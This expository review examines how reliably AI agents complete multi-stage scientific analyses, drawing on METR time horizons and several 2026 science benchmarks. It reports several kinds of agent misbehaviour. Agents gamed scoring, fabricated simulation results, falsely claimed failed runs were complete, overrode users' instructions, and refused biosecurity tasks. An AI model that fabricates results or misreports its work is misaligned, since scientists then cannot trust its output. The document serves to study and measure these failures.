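If the stages of a task are independent, the task's chance of success is the product of the stages' success rates. Seven stages that each succeed 95 per cent of the time give 0.95⁷, or 70 per cent. To reach 95 per cent overall, each stage would have to succeed 99.3 per cent of the time. Sixty runs without a failure are barely enough to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that a stage succeeds more than 95 per cent of the time, and showing 99.3 per cent would take about 410.

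Multiplying the stages' success rates gives too low a figure for overall success when the same conditions make every stage easy or hard. For example, clean data might let all seven stages succeed, while noisy data might make them all fail. If it isn't known how the stages are related, overall success could be anywhere from 65 per cent, if no two stages ever fail in the same run, to 95 per cent, if they always fail together.

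It is also too pessimistic when the agent can catch and fix its mistakes. Suppose a check after each stage detects 80 per cent of failures and never rejects a correct result, and the agent gets one retry, with the same chance of success, after each detected failure. Each stage then succeeds 98.8 per cent of the time and the whole task 92 per cent, so even an imperfect check can prevent most failures of the whole task.

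Multiplying the stages' success rates overestimates how often a full run succeeds if each stage was tested with correct inputs, because in a full run each stage receives whatever the previous one produced. Agents may also behave differently when the task is longer. In the fly-optogenetics study, they cut corners in the combined analysis that they had not cut in the separate stages. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) notes that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. Testing each stage alone does not reveal that weakness, so a laboratory also needs some complete runs.

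### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how agents' success rates decline as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon is not how long an agent can work by itself, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

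METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. Each model then attempts every task, currently six times, and staff look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls with length. The 80 per cent horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve passes through 80 per cent.

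METR first estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR's report as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Even by the modest standard of four successes in five, the agent was therefore dependable only on jobs less than a fifth as long as those it could do half the time.

These two values determine the curve, with *b* at about 0.81. Extending the curve would give GPT-5 a 95 per cent horizon of about four minutes and a 99 per cent horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The extrapolation is therefore rough, but it suggests how much shorter tasks must be for GPT-5 to complete them with high reliability.

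The same curve can be used to check the multiplication rule. It gives GPT-5 a 66 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task. If an eight-hour task were eight independent one-hour tasks in a row, the chance would be 0.66⁸, or about 4 per cent. Real long tasks don't divide so neatly, and an agent that can handle the start of a project is probably suited to the rest of it. At least on METR's tasks, multiplying seems to underestimate the chance of success.

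METR also reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third in every run, failed about a third in every run, and solved the rest only in some runs. Its consistency on these tasks was therefore at least about 0.67, higher than a coin toss would give. But a scientist who saw one success would not know whether the task was one that GPT-5 solved in every run.

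#### The latest values and their limits

Newer models have much longer horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours at 50 per cent success, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the figure literally because the test suite contains few very long tasks and staff often had to guess how long a person would need for them. The model also solved nearly every task, so the suite can barely distinguish it from a better model. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

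METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities that are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Its staff found none of the designs useful, but rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

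For scientific work, the choice of tasks matters more than the exact number of hours. METR's original suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with complete instructions and automatic scoring. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Writing a simulation script may closely resemble METR's tasks, while tracking flies in a video probably doesn't. A scientist therefore can't work out a model's chance of success on her analysis from its published horizon and the time the analysis would take.

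Her estimate of three hours would also mean something different from METR's. METR timed skilled people who were new to each project, and they would take longer than someone who had worked with the same code for years. A task that takes her an hour might count as several hours on METR's scale.

Evidence from OpenAI also suggests that benchmark horizons overstate performance on real work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks assigned by the company's employees than on METR's original suite. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's figures that the length of real research tasks its models complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. These figures cover only four months at one company, and people disagree about how to interpret the gap. The employees' tasks are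 also messier than a well-specified analysis with a fixed dataset and a strict checker, so the shortfall may be smaller on work that a laboratory prepares in this way.

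## Success rates on benchmarks of specified workflows

METR's tasks are mostly software work, so benchmarks built from scientific tasks are a better guide for a scientist. Several published in 2026 give the agent a fixed goal, fixed input data and a list of required outputs. The best agents passed about 20 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark. Much of that spread comes from how strict the pass mark is, how the makers chose the tasks, and how recent the tested models were.

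### FrontierChallenge: every requirement or no pass

*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 97 tasks from chemistry, materials science and biology. The team, which works for the AI developer Apodex, collected 300 workflows. It published 97, drawn at random from those that can be graded without GPUs, and keeps the rest private.

Each task includes a description of the goal, the input data, the installed software, a list of required outputs and a grading procedure hidden from the agent. In one task, the agent gets an image of a thin-layer chromatography plate, on which different substances travel different distances. The plate's eight lanes hold reference samples and samples taken from a reaction over two hours. The agent has to measure the spots, work out how far the reaction had progressed at each time, and apply a supplied rule to recommend when to stop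 it. The lines on the plate are deliberately tilted, so the agent must measure distances separately in each lane. It has to deliver a script, five tables, an annotated image, a profile of each lane and a report.

A grading program checks the files, the numbers and whether the code runs. For requirements that need judgement, such as the quality of a report, GPT-5.6 Sol rates the result three times and the program averages the ratings. A run passes only if it scores at least 99.9 out of 100 points.

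GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code each passed 20 of the 97 tasks, or 20.6 per cent. Their partial scores were 87.9 and 86.6. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 passed 17 tasks each, and the weakest model, GLM-5.2, passed three. The two leaders did better on the 23 tasks labelled "medium", passing 39 and 43 per cent of them, than on the 74 labelled "hard".

Each system attempted each task only once, so the results do not measure consistency, and the ranking is imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 20 passes in 97 runs is roughly 14 to 30 per cent, so a lead of three tasks is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

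Apodex also built one of the tested models and one of the scaffolds. That doesn't seem to have helped its model, which passed 12 tasks in the company's own scaffold and 10 in Claude Code. The conflict of interest would matter more for a future Apodex model, because the company holds the private tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's role as grader is a bigger concern, because it rated its own work and tied for first. Su and colleagues did not repeat the grading with another model to see whether the ranking would change.

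Results also differ widely between fields, which the average does not show. In this table, the system with the highest partial score in a field may not be the one with the most passes.

| Field | Tasks | Highest partial score | Most tasks passed by one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry | 20 | 91.7 | 12 |
| Molecular dynamics | 16 | 93.7 | 6 |
| Materials characterisation | 22 | 88.1 | 2 |
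| Analytical chemistry | 23 | 87.6 | 1 |
| Life science | 10 | 76.8 | 2 |
| Electrochemistry and environment | 6 | 94.9 | 0 |

Grok passed 18 of the 36 tasks in quantum chemistry and molecular dynamics, two fields that consist largely of computer simulation. It passed only 2 of the 61 tasks in other fields.

### How 94.9 points can go with no passes

Thirteen combinations of model and scaffold each attempted six electrochemistry tasks. All 78 runs failed, although the best system averaged 94.9 points. Either the agents kept making some small mistake, or the benchmark requires something unreasonable.

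In the failure analysis, the judge model had found a shortcoming in the outputs of 85 per cent of failed runs in electrochemistry, 95 per cent in analytical chemistry and 97 per cent in materials characterisation, but only 43 per cent in quantum chemistry. So in the fields with almost no passes, agents usually lost points on a model's judgement. This could be because agents calculate well but write careless reports, or because the judge is too strict.

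Averaging three ratings does little to protect a good result from a strict judge. If a requirement is worth three points and one of the three ratings gives it none, the total falls from 100 to 99 and the run fails. Suppose a task has ten such requirements, and therefore 30 ratings. If the judge wrongly rejects good work 2 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a flawless submission would pass 55 per cent of the time, or 21 per cent if the error rate were 5 per cent.

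Su and colleagues report neither the judge's error rate nor a human expert's score, so their figures can't show whether the agents or the grading caused the failures. They also warn that the differences between fields partly reflect differences in grading. When every agent failed the same videos in the fly experiment, the answer key was wrong, and 78 failures out of 78 are a good reason to check the answer key first here too. The tasks are public, so an electrochemist could test the grading program by doing one of the six and submitting the result.

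Neither number measures how likely the science is to be right. One wound-healing task, for example, requires migration rates from 18 microscope images, statistical tests and two labelled plots. A run could fail because of a plot even if every rate is correct, and another run could lose the same few points because its main conclusion is wrong. Scientists who want to use these results have to check which requirements the agents missed.

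The agents' closing messages are little help in identifying failed runs. Su and colleagues searched the last message of 970 Claude Code runs for words that signal completion, and found such words in 75.5 per cent of the 849 failed runs and 90.1 per cent of the 121 that passed. Accepting only the runs with such a message would raise the pass rate among accepted runs from 12 to about 15 per cent.

Some of those claims were nearly true, because a run that missed one of thirty requirements counts as failed. But 61 per cent of the runs that scored below 50 points also ended with a statement that the task was complete.

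Error messages in the log are no better as a warning sign of failure, since at least one tool error occurred in 94 per cent of passing runs and 81 per cent of failed ones.

### Terminal-Bench-Science: from 30 to 68 per cent

A low score is stronger evidence against the agents if someone has shown that the tasks can be solved. In August 2026, Terminal-Bench, a project that began with software tasks, released version 0.1 of Terminal-Bench-Science, an effort led by researchers at Stanford University. It has 70 tasks, each based on a practising researcher's work: 19 in the life sciences, 17 in the physical sciences, 17 in mathematics, 9 in engineering and 8 in the Earth sciences. In one task, the agent must use satellite images and an expert's written protocol to classify how each of 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet drained.

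Each task must pass several rounds of review. Scientists check that it is realistic, and engineers check that its tests match the instructions. According to *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a page by Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, the reviewers also run the reference solution, ordinary agents and an agent that tries to cheat. The reference solution shows that the task can be passed without cheating, and the cheating agent shows whether a shortcut would work. Grading takes place in a separate environment from the agent's work. FrontierChallenge also hides its grading material, but Su and colleagues do not describe a trial with a cheating agent.

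Each model attempts each task three times, for a total of 210 runs per model. At release, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the highest pass rate, at 30.0 per cent, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 22.4 per cent. By October 2026, the leaderboard had changed completely.

| Model | Model released | Pass rate (%) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 68.1 | $4,997 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 63.3 | $4,874 |
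| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 40.0 | $6,250 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.0 | $6,990 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 22.4 | $4,220 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 September | 15.7 | $386 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 10.5 | $5,840 |

Astra's figure is close to the 65 per cent that its developer reported. Its lead over Opus 5.5 is 10 runs out of 210, which is too small to tell which is better. The leaderboard gives Astra's score a margin of error of 3.2 points, which matches one standard error for 210 independent runs. But repeated runs of the same task are not independent, so the standard error could be as high as 5.6 points, the value for 70 independent runs. The 95 per cent interval therefore extends at least 6 points either way, and perhaps 11.

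The gain since July is far larger than that, but uneven across fields. Astra passed 80 per cent of its runs in mathematics and 79 per cent in the Earth sciences, compared with 60 per cent in the life sciences and 59 per cent in the physical sciences. The Earth science figure is based on only eight tasks.

If the listed cost covers all 210 runs, Astra costs about $24 per run and $35 per success. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fails five times out of six, but each success costs only about $12. DeepSeek is the better value only if checking the results costs almost nothing and catches the extra wrong ones.

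### When the analysis runs but the conclusion is wrong

Unlike the Greenland task, which comes with a written method, *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents only a question and the data. Its 21 tasks come from five published studies that measured gene activity in individual cells, on subjects ranging from melanoma to lungs damaged by COVID-19. The agent must reach a specific biological conclusion and express it in a fixed vocabulary, so that a program can compare it with the correct answer.

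The team, at the company LatchBio, kept a task only if someone could reproduce the published conclusion from the data the agent would receive. It also added tempting wrong answers, such as the one a person would expect from a textbook.

Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code did best of the 17 combinations of model and scaffold, passing 16 of 63 runs (25.4 per cent). Gemini 3.5 Flash in the Pi scaffold came second with 14 passes. Together, the 17 combinations passed 125 of 1,068 completed runs (11.7 per cent). Five tasks had no passing runs.

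Since each system had three attempts per task, the results also show how far one success can be trusted. Opus 4.8 solved eight of the 21 tasks at least once, but only two of them in all three runs. It solved four tasks twice and two tasks once. For a randomly chosen run among its 16 successes, the chance that another run of the same task also succeeded was 63 per cent. A scientist who tries the agent once, gets a correct conclusion and hands over the next dataset would have odds not much better than that, and the next dataset may be harder.

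The choice of scaffold mattered even when the total number of passes was the same. GPT-5.5 passed 10 runs in Codex and 10 in Pi, but it solved different tasks in each.

Agents usually failed by running a plausible analysis and then drawing a conclusion that the data did not support, rather than by crashing. In one task, the team swapped the labels of single cells and tumour clusters without changing the measurements, to see whether agents would notice. Many changed the result back to what biologists would expect, or only partly followed the data. In another task, agents had to decide whether one family of signals dominated the communication between human and monkey cells in an embryo. No family did, but agents tended to name the one with the largest raw count, and only 2 of 50 runs passed.

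No system passed a task about tumour cells attached to immune cells. Certain genes were more active in the attached tumour cells, but the measurement came after the cells had joined, so it couldn't show whether contact had caused the difference. The agents still made a causal claim. Such silent errors are hard to spot because the conclusion reads like one from a journal article.

Partial scores are as hard to interpret here as in FrontierChallenge. Four models rated the steps of each run against a checklist. Failed runs received 59 per cent of the marks on average and successful runs 76 per cent. An agent can do more than half of the analysis properly and still reach the wrong biological conclusion. But some agents may have failed because of the fixed vocabulary, since the program rejects valid conclusions that nobody anticipated, as Diks and colleagues admit.

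### Shorter analyses in bioinformatics

Agents did better and more consistently on shorter tasks, though their results were still poor. *EpiBench* (2026) covers 106 short analyses in epigenomics, the study of chemical marks and packaging that affect which genes are active. GPT-5.5 in Pi did best, passing 143 of 318 runs (45.0 per cent). It solved 58 tasks at least once and 36 of those in all three runs. Given one pass, the chance that another run of the same task also passed was 85 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for Opus 4.8 on the long tasks. The two benchmarks differ in more than length, but a single success seems to be better evidence of reliability on a short analysis.

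Results elsewhere in biology are similar. *TxBench-PP* (2026) found that no system scored above 60 per cent on 100 tasks about the early testing of drugs. In *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), where agents analyse the genomes of disease-causing microbes, the two best systems succeeded in about half of the attempts that could be graded.

Some agents refused to do the work, presumably because requests about dangerous microbes trigger safety rules. A refusal is at least a visible failure, but the benchmark leaves refusals out of the pass rate. Anthropic's models refused between 18 and 31 per cent of the tasks, so one of the two leaders, Opus 4.8 in Pi, completed at most about 41 per cent of all tasks correctly. OpenAI's models refused 27 to 29 per cent in Pi but only 8 or 9 per cent in Codex, so a laboratory that runs into refusals could try other software before giving up on the model.

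*OmicsBench* (October 2026) divides 97 research-sized analyses into 662 smaller tasks and gives them to the agent one after another in a single session. All twelve models did worse after the first task, and also did worse on tasks that built on their own earlier answers. Retries recovered only part of the loss. This supports the suspicion from the fly experiment that agents do a stage less well when it is part of a long analysis.

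The most common reason for failure in *OmicsBench* was that agents followed their usual methods instead of the instructions, most often by selecting results with their own criterion. If a scientist asks for all genes that pass one threshold and the agent instead applies one common in published papers, the resulting list will look normal. A program that recomputes the selection from the agent's intermediate table would catch this error.

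### How the choice of tasks lowers the score

Benchmark makers look for tasks that agents fail, because a test that every model passes can't show which model is better. These rates therefore don't measure the chance that an agent will succeed at an ordinary piece of laboratory work. According to its website, Terminal-Bench-Science received 920 proposals and accepted 70, and its reviewers rejected tasks that the best current models already solved easily. The project asks researchers for work that agents should be able to do but can't yet. Diks and colleagues studied the runs of several models to make their tasks harder. For *LabBench*, a test of choosing the next experiment, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) reworked any task that an agent passed trivially.

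A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent would pass a share *p* of all the proposed tasks, and the reviewers keep every task it fails but only a share *s* of those it passes. Its pass rate on the finished benchmark is then

r = ps / (ps + 1 − p)

and solving for *p* gives

p = r / (r + s(1 − r))

For a measured rate of 30 per cent, the rate on the original proposals would be as follows.

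| Share of solved tasks that reviewers keep (s) | Pass rate on all proposals (p) |
|---|---|
| All | 30% |
| Half | 46% |
| A quarter | 63% |
| A tenth | 81% |

A score of 30 per cent could therefore come from an agent that fails most of the proposed work or from one that does four fifths of it. Terminal-Bench-Science doesn't publish *s*. Many of the 850 missing proposals never became finished tasks, and reviewers rejected others because they were vague or unrealistic. Scientists had picked the proposals as a challenge, so even the full set was not routine work.

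FrontierChallenge excludes single-step tasks, and its released set has none labelled "easy", but Su and colleagues don't describe dropping tasks because agents had solved them. Its low pass rates are probably due more to the rule that every requirement must be met than to task selection.

Task selection can also exaggerate progress. The Terminal-Bench-Science team calibrated version 0.1 against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the set may contain tasks that are especially hard for those two models, which would give an advantage to a new model with different weaknesses. As a rough check, Opus 5, Sol and Claude Fable 5 all scored 12 to 13 points lower than on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a broader set of tasks from the same project. The team does not name Fable 5 as a calibration model, so the selection seems to have made the tasks harder for models in general, and most of the jump to 68 per cent is probably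 real.

Scores on a hard benchmark go out of date quickly because its tasks are just beyond what agents can do when it is released. Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier set of 89 tasks, was designed to keep the best models below 50 per cent, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. Snorkel AI later counted 142 results, of which 65 were above 50 per cent and 22 had reached 70 per cent. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the best score more than doubled between two models released six weeks apart.

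FrontierChallenge, scBench-Long and EpiBench report no scores for Astra or Opus 5.5. Opus 4.8, which has the highest score on scBench-Long, scores 10.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63.3 per cent for Opus 5.5. Today's best agents would therefore probably score much higher than 25 per cent on scBench-Long, though the size of a gain can differ between benchmarks. On LabBench, where the agent has to decide what to do next, Astra and Opus 5.5 each met only about 41 per cent of the criteria.

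The next release of Terminal-Bench-Science, version 0.2, will probably lower scores again, because the team plans to calibrate new tasks against stronger models and retire tasks that agents have mastered. Contributors had until 5 October 2026 to submit tasks. A fall in the best agent's score from 68 to, say, 35 per cent would then reflect only the change in tasks.

On problems with a single checkable answer, the newest models come close to a perfect score. A Russian news report, *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), describes a test of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that call for known methods rather than new ideas. Each would take a leading expert most of a day. Astra solved 49 at an average cost of under $3, Opus 5.5 solved 46 and GLM 5.3 solved 21. The physicists grading the test first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the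 mistakes were in their own solutions. The one problem that no model solved was ambiguously worded.

Benchmarks can also overstate how reliable agents are on ordinary work, because experts have tested and revised the tasks beforehand, as they did in the fly experiment. Selection has the opposite effect, making the published rates too low, and no study has measured the two effects side by side.

*BioAgent Bench* (2026) is closer to ordinary work because it uses standard bioinformatics pipelines. Even with the models of January 2026, the best agents completed these pipelines at high rates without elaborate scaffolds. But they chose input files on superficial grounds, hardly checked whether the data were valid, and were easily distracted by irrelevant material. Such an agent will do well on a tidy folder of data but may analyse the wrong file if the folder also contains last year's version.

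## Success in routine analysis and reproduction

Researchers spend much of their time on work that someone has done before, such as rerunning published code, reproducing a result from its description, or applying a standard method to new data. The answer is often known in advance, so it should be easy to measure how often an agent gets it right. Few studies have done so, and most report only that an agent completed an analysis once.

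### Rerunning published code

In 2024, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues released CORE-Bench, a set of 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent receives a paper's code and data and must answer questions about the results. At the hardest level, it must also install the software and work out which scripts to run. The best agent at the time succeeded on 21 per cent of the hardest tasks.

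In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent in the benchmark team's own scaffold and 78 per cent in Claude Code. The team then corrected grading errors by hand, which raised the Claude Code score to 95 per cent, and declared the benchmark solved. With the same model throughout, changing the scaffold added 36 points and regrading added 17.

The 95 per cent figure applies to code that somebody had already got to run, because the papers came from Code Ocean, a website where researchers publish code together with a working software environment. A laboratory that picks papers at random will find missing data and dead links, which an agent often can't repair. Rerunning code also repeats its mistakes. If the original script mixes up two columns, the agent will reproduce the paper's incorrect number.

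### Rebuilding a result from the paper

SciFi's calorimeter reproduction started from published code and a trained network. Reproducing a result from the paper alone is much harder, because the agent must write the code itself and papers omit many details. On ReplicationBench, which tests this with astrophysics papers, the best models of 2025 scored below 20 per cent.

*Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents ten particle physics tasks based on four searches for new particles by CMS, one of the large detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Each search paper predicts how many collisions of a certain kind the detector would record if a particular hypothetical particle existed. Physicists outside the collaboration often rebuild these predictions to test theories the paper did not consider. The agents had to do the first step of this work, which is to reproduce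 the published counts.

An agent received the paper, the particle's properties, the standard simulation programs and an empty table with one row for each range of the measured quantity. It had to simulate collisions, apply the paper's selection rules, fill in the table, and submit its code and a short report. It had 2.5 hours and 128 processor cores.

The error measure compares the agent's count ŷₖ in each row with the published count yₖ:

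d = √( Σₖ (ŷₖ − yₖ)² / Σₖ yₖ² )

A table of zeros gives *d* = 1. If the agent gets the shape of the distribution exactly right but multiplies every count by a factor *c*, then *d* = |*c* − 1|. A run passes if *d* is below 0.33, so it can pass with counts that are wrong by almost a third. Faroughy and colleagues chose this limit because it was Claude Opus 4.7's worst result on any of the ten tasks when a physicist supervised it.

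Each agent attempted each task three times. The next table gives the number of tasks on which each agent's average error was below 0.33, first for error in the counts and then for error in the shape of the distribution alone.

| Agent | Tasks with counts within the limit | Tasks with shape within the limit | Average cost per task | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | $10.71 | 34 |
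| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | $14.21 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | $7.63 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini in Codex | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | $3.66 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V4 in ForgeCode | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | $0.89 | 102 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | $1.09 | 18 |

One bad run can raise the average error even when other runs pass, so these figures are not pass rates. On one task, GPT-5.5's three runs had an average error of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is only possible if at least one run passed.

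The agents had more trouble with the total number of events than with the shape. To get from simulated collisions to an expected count, a physicist multiplies four numbers:

expected count = size of the dataset × production rate × probability of the right decay × share of simulated events that pass the selection

Only the last number varies from row to row. An agent that looks up the production rate for the wrong particle mass, or counts the decay probability twice, will get a distribution with the right shape but the wrong height. On one task, Opus 4.7 had an average shape error of 0.04 but an average total error of 11.3, so its counts were typically about 12 times too high. A scientist who glanced at the plot would probably see nothing wrong. She could check the other three numbers by hand in a few minutes, and Faroughy and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate tool for this step.

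Agents seldom ran out of time. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 used about a quarter of the 150 minutes allowed, on average. In one run, Opus 4.7 noticed that the detector simulation treated an invisible particle as visible, and fixed the error. But it submitted the counts from the faulty version because the corrected simulation had not finished.

Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 364 runs, including some from a simpler version of the tasks, and judged 6 per cent to be fabricated. Some agents had typed in made-up numbers, and some had replaced the simulation with a formula. Haiku 4.5 produced most of the fabricated runs. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 produced a usable result every time. The error averages leave out fabricated runs, which makes the weaker agents look better than they were.

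Faroughy and colleagues conclude that no unsupervised agent reliably matches a supervised one. The supervised agent compared its counts with the published ones, and a physicist decided whether a discrepancy came from the detector simulation or a coding mistake. The unsupervised agents were not allowed to use the published counts, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the physicist's judgement.

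A scientist who rebuilds a published search has the published counts and could let the agent test its code against them. The agent would then have a score to improve, which helped a lot in the fly experiment. But the agent could also reach the right total by inserting an unexplained factor, so she should keep a second prediction from the same paper, for a different particle mass, as a hidden check.

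### From one prompt to a finished measurement

*Collider-Bench* covers only simulated signals, but a full measurement also needs real data, a background estimate and a list of uncertainties. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* reports that Claude Code "succeeds in automating all stages of a typical analysis". Physicists, most of them at MIT, published the paper in March 2026 and revised it in June.

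In the Just Furnish Context framework, the scientist's prompt specifies what to measure and where the data is. The framework adds long instructions on how a physics analysis proceeds, which software to use and how to present plots. One agent coordinates the work, and fresh agents plan the analysis, write the code and review the results. One reviewer sees only the prompt and the finished document, so it judges the work as an outside referee would. Another reviewer runs fixed checks for impossible results, such as a negative number of events, and the agent that makes the final decision isn't allowed to downgrade these findings.

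The agents develop the analysis without looking at the real data in the region where the signal should appear. This practice, called blinding, keeps analysts from adjusting an analysis until it gives the answer they expect. The agents next run the analysis on a random 10 per cent of these data. The framework then stops until a person approves the use of the rest, asks for changes or ends the project.

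The team ran six analyses with Claude Opus 4.8. Five used archived data from ALEPH, a detector at CERN's former electron–positron collider LEP, and one used public CMS data. Each took roughly ten hours, including review.

The team compared nine of the resulting numbers with published values, and eight were within two standard deviations. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard deviations too low. The agent's report attributes this to an imperfect correction for how many events pass the selection at energies away from the peak.

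Agreement within two standard deviations is weak evidence of accuracy when the uncertainty is large. The agent measured the signal strength of the Higgs boson, which is the observed rate divided by the rate that the Standard Model of particle physics predicts. Its value was 1.20 ± 1.13, compared with CMS's published 1.01 ± 0.41. The agent's value is about one standard deviation from zero, so by the same test it also agrees with there being no Higgs boson. Much of the uncertainty in the agent's value comes from the small public dataset. For the strength of the strong nuclear force, the agent's value was 9.8 per cent too low, with an uncertainty of 17 per cent. The team warns against treating either value as precise.

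The documents were better than one might expect from these numbers. The agents identified sensible sources of uncertainty and compared their lists with those in published analyses. But they often described a problem correctly in the limitations section without fixing it, which the team calls their most characteristic habit. Some of the figures in the reports were nonsensical, even though several agents had reviewed them.

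The team ran each analysis only once with Opus 4.8, so a success rate can't be estimated. They also repeated the Higgs analysis once with GPT-5.5, which gave a value near or somewhat above the Standard Model's, and once with Claude Fable 5, which gave a negative value. The uncertainties are large enough that the three results are consistent, and the comparison can't show which model is most reliable.

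### How much the published answers helped

Access to the literature almost certainly made these analyses easier. The framework requires the agent to survey two or three published analyses before choosing a strategy. For the ALEPH data, the agent could also search 575 papers, proceedings and theses from the experiment. The team found that the agents consistently made the same main choices as the original physicists, which the team says it wanted. Relying on earlier work is not a problem for a laboratory with a routine analysis, since a new student would read the same papers. However, the study provides little evidence about how agents would handle measurements without a close precedent.

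A known answer can also affect when an analysis stops. After the human approval, the first fit to the full CMS data gave a Higgs signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then replaced a rough guess that let the largest background vary by 35 per cent with a measurement of that background, which it had already made but not used in the fit. The signal strength rose to 1.20.

The change was physically justified, but the agent made it after seeing the result, and the first value was already compatible with the expected value of 1. If the first fit had given 1.01, the agent might never have revisited the background. If the quantity had been unknown, neither the agent nor its supervisor could have told from the value alone that something needed fixing.

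The agents do not seem to have simply copied the known values. A copied value for the width of the Z boson would not have been wrong by 3.4 standard deviations, since the correct value is in every reference table.

One of the six analyses had no published result to reproduce. It measured the primary Lund jet plane, a map of the angles and momenta at which a spray of particles splits, which the team believes nobody had measured in electron–positron collisions. The agent produced a complete result, but the team offers it only as a candidate for others to check. In the first draft, the agent claimed that the data ruled out the standard simulations "at high significance". A reviewing agent traced this claim to a careless treatment of the uncertainties, and it does not appear in the final version. The largest uncertainty, about 3 per cent, can't be tested in the usual way because only one simulation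 of the full detector exists.

### A measurement with physicists in charge

In *Agentic AI*, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) also used ALEPH data, but physicists made the decisions. They measured thrust, which describes how closely the particles from a collision line up along a single axis, in 1.33 million collisions from 1994. Claude and Codex wrote all the analysis code. The physicists supplied the published thrust measurement, older analysis programs and internal notes on the data, and gave instructions step by step, as they would to a graduate student.

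A physicist had to approve the agents' decisions about which events to select, how strongly to smooth the corrected distribution, how to combine the uncertainties, how to present the final figures, and how to interpret the result. Some instructions included a stopping criterion. For example, the analysis has to correct for the detector's distortion of the distribution it measures. The physicists required that applying the distortion to the corrected distribution reproduce the measured one within statistical precision, which an agent can test by itself.

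Other checks required someone to inspect the results. The physicists compared the number of events left after each selection step with the published figures. They also looked at how the events were distributed around the beam and found an excess at one angle, which they traced to a particular region of the detector before going on. Just Furnish Context leaves such checks to reviewing agents, which struggle to inspect plots.

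Badea and colleagues show that agents can write the code for a precise measurement if physicists direct them. The physicists' constant corrections make the thrust measurement easier to trust, but they also make it harder to tell what the agents would have got wrong alone. In Just Furnish Context, the agents also chose the methods and mostly arrived at plausible values. A laboratory can conclude from the two studies that this kind of work is worth trying with an agent, but because each measurement was made only once, it can't predict how many of its own analyses would come out right.

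### Hundreds of runs on a fixed procedure

Physicists at BESIII, a detector in Beijing, measure how often particles decay in particular ways, repeating almost the same analysis for each decay or collision energy. *DrSai* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system built for this work.

DrSai gives its agents far less freedom than Just Furnish Context does. Every measurement follows the same twelve steps. For most of the code, the model only fills in a form with details such as the particles and the selection criteria, and a program inserts these into templates that physicists wrote. When the team switched the templates off, none of the generated analysis code worked. Giving the model examples from published papers helped much less, and DeepSeek-V4-flash did better without them in a test.

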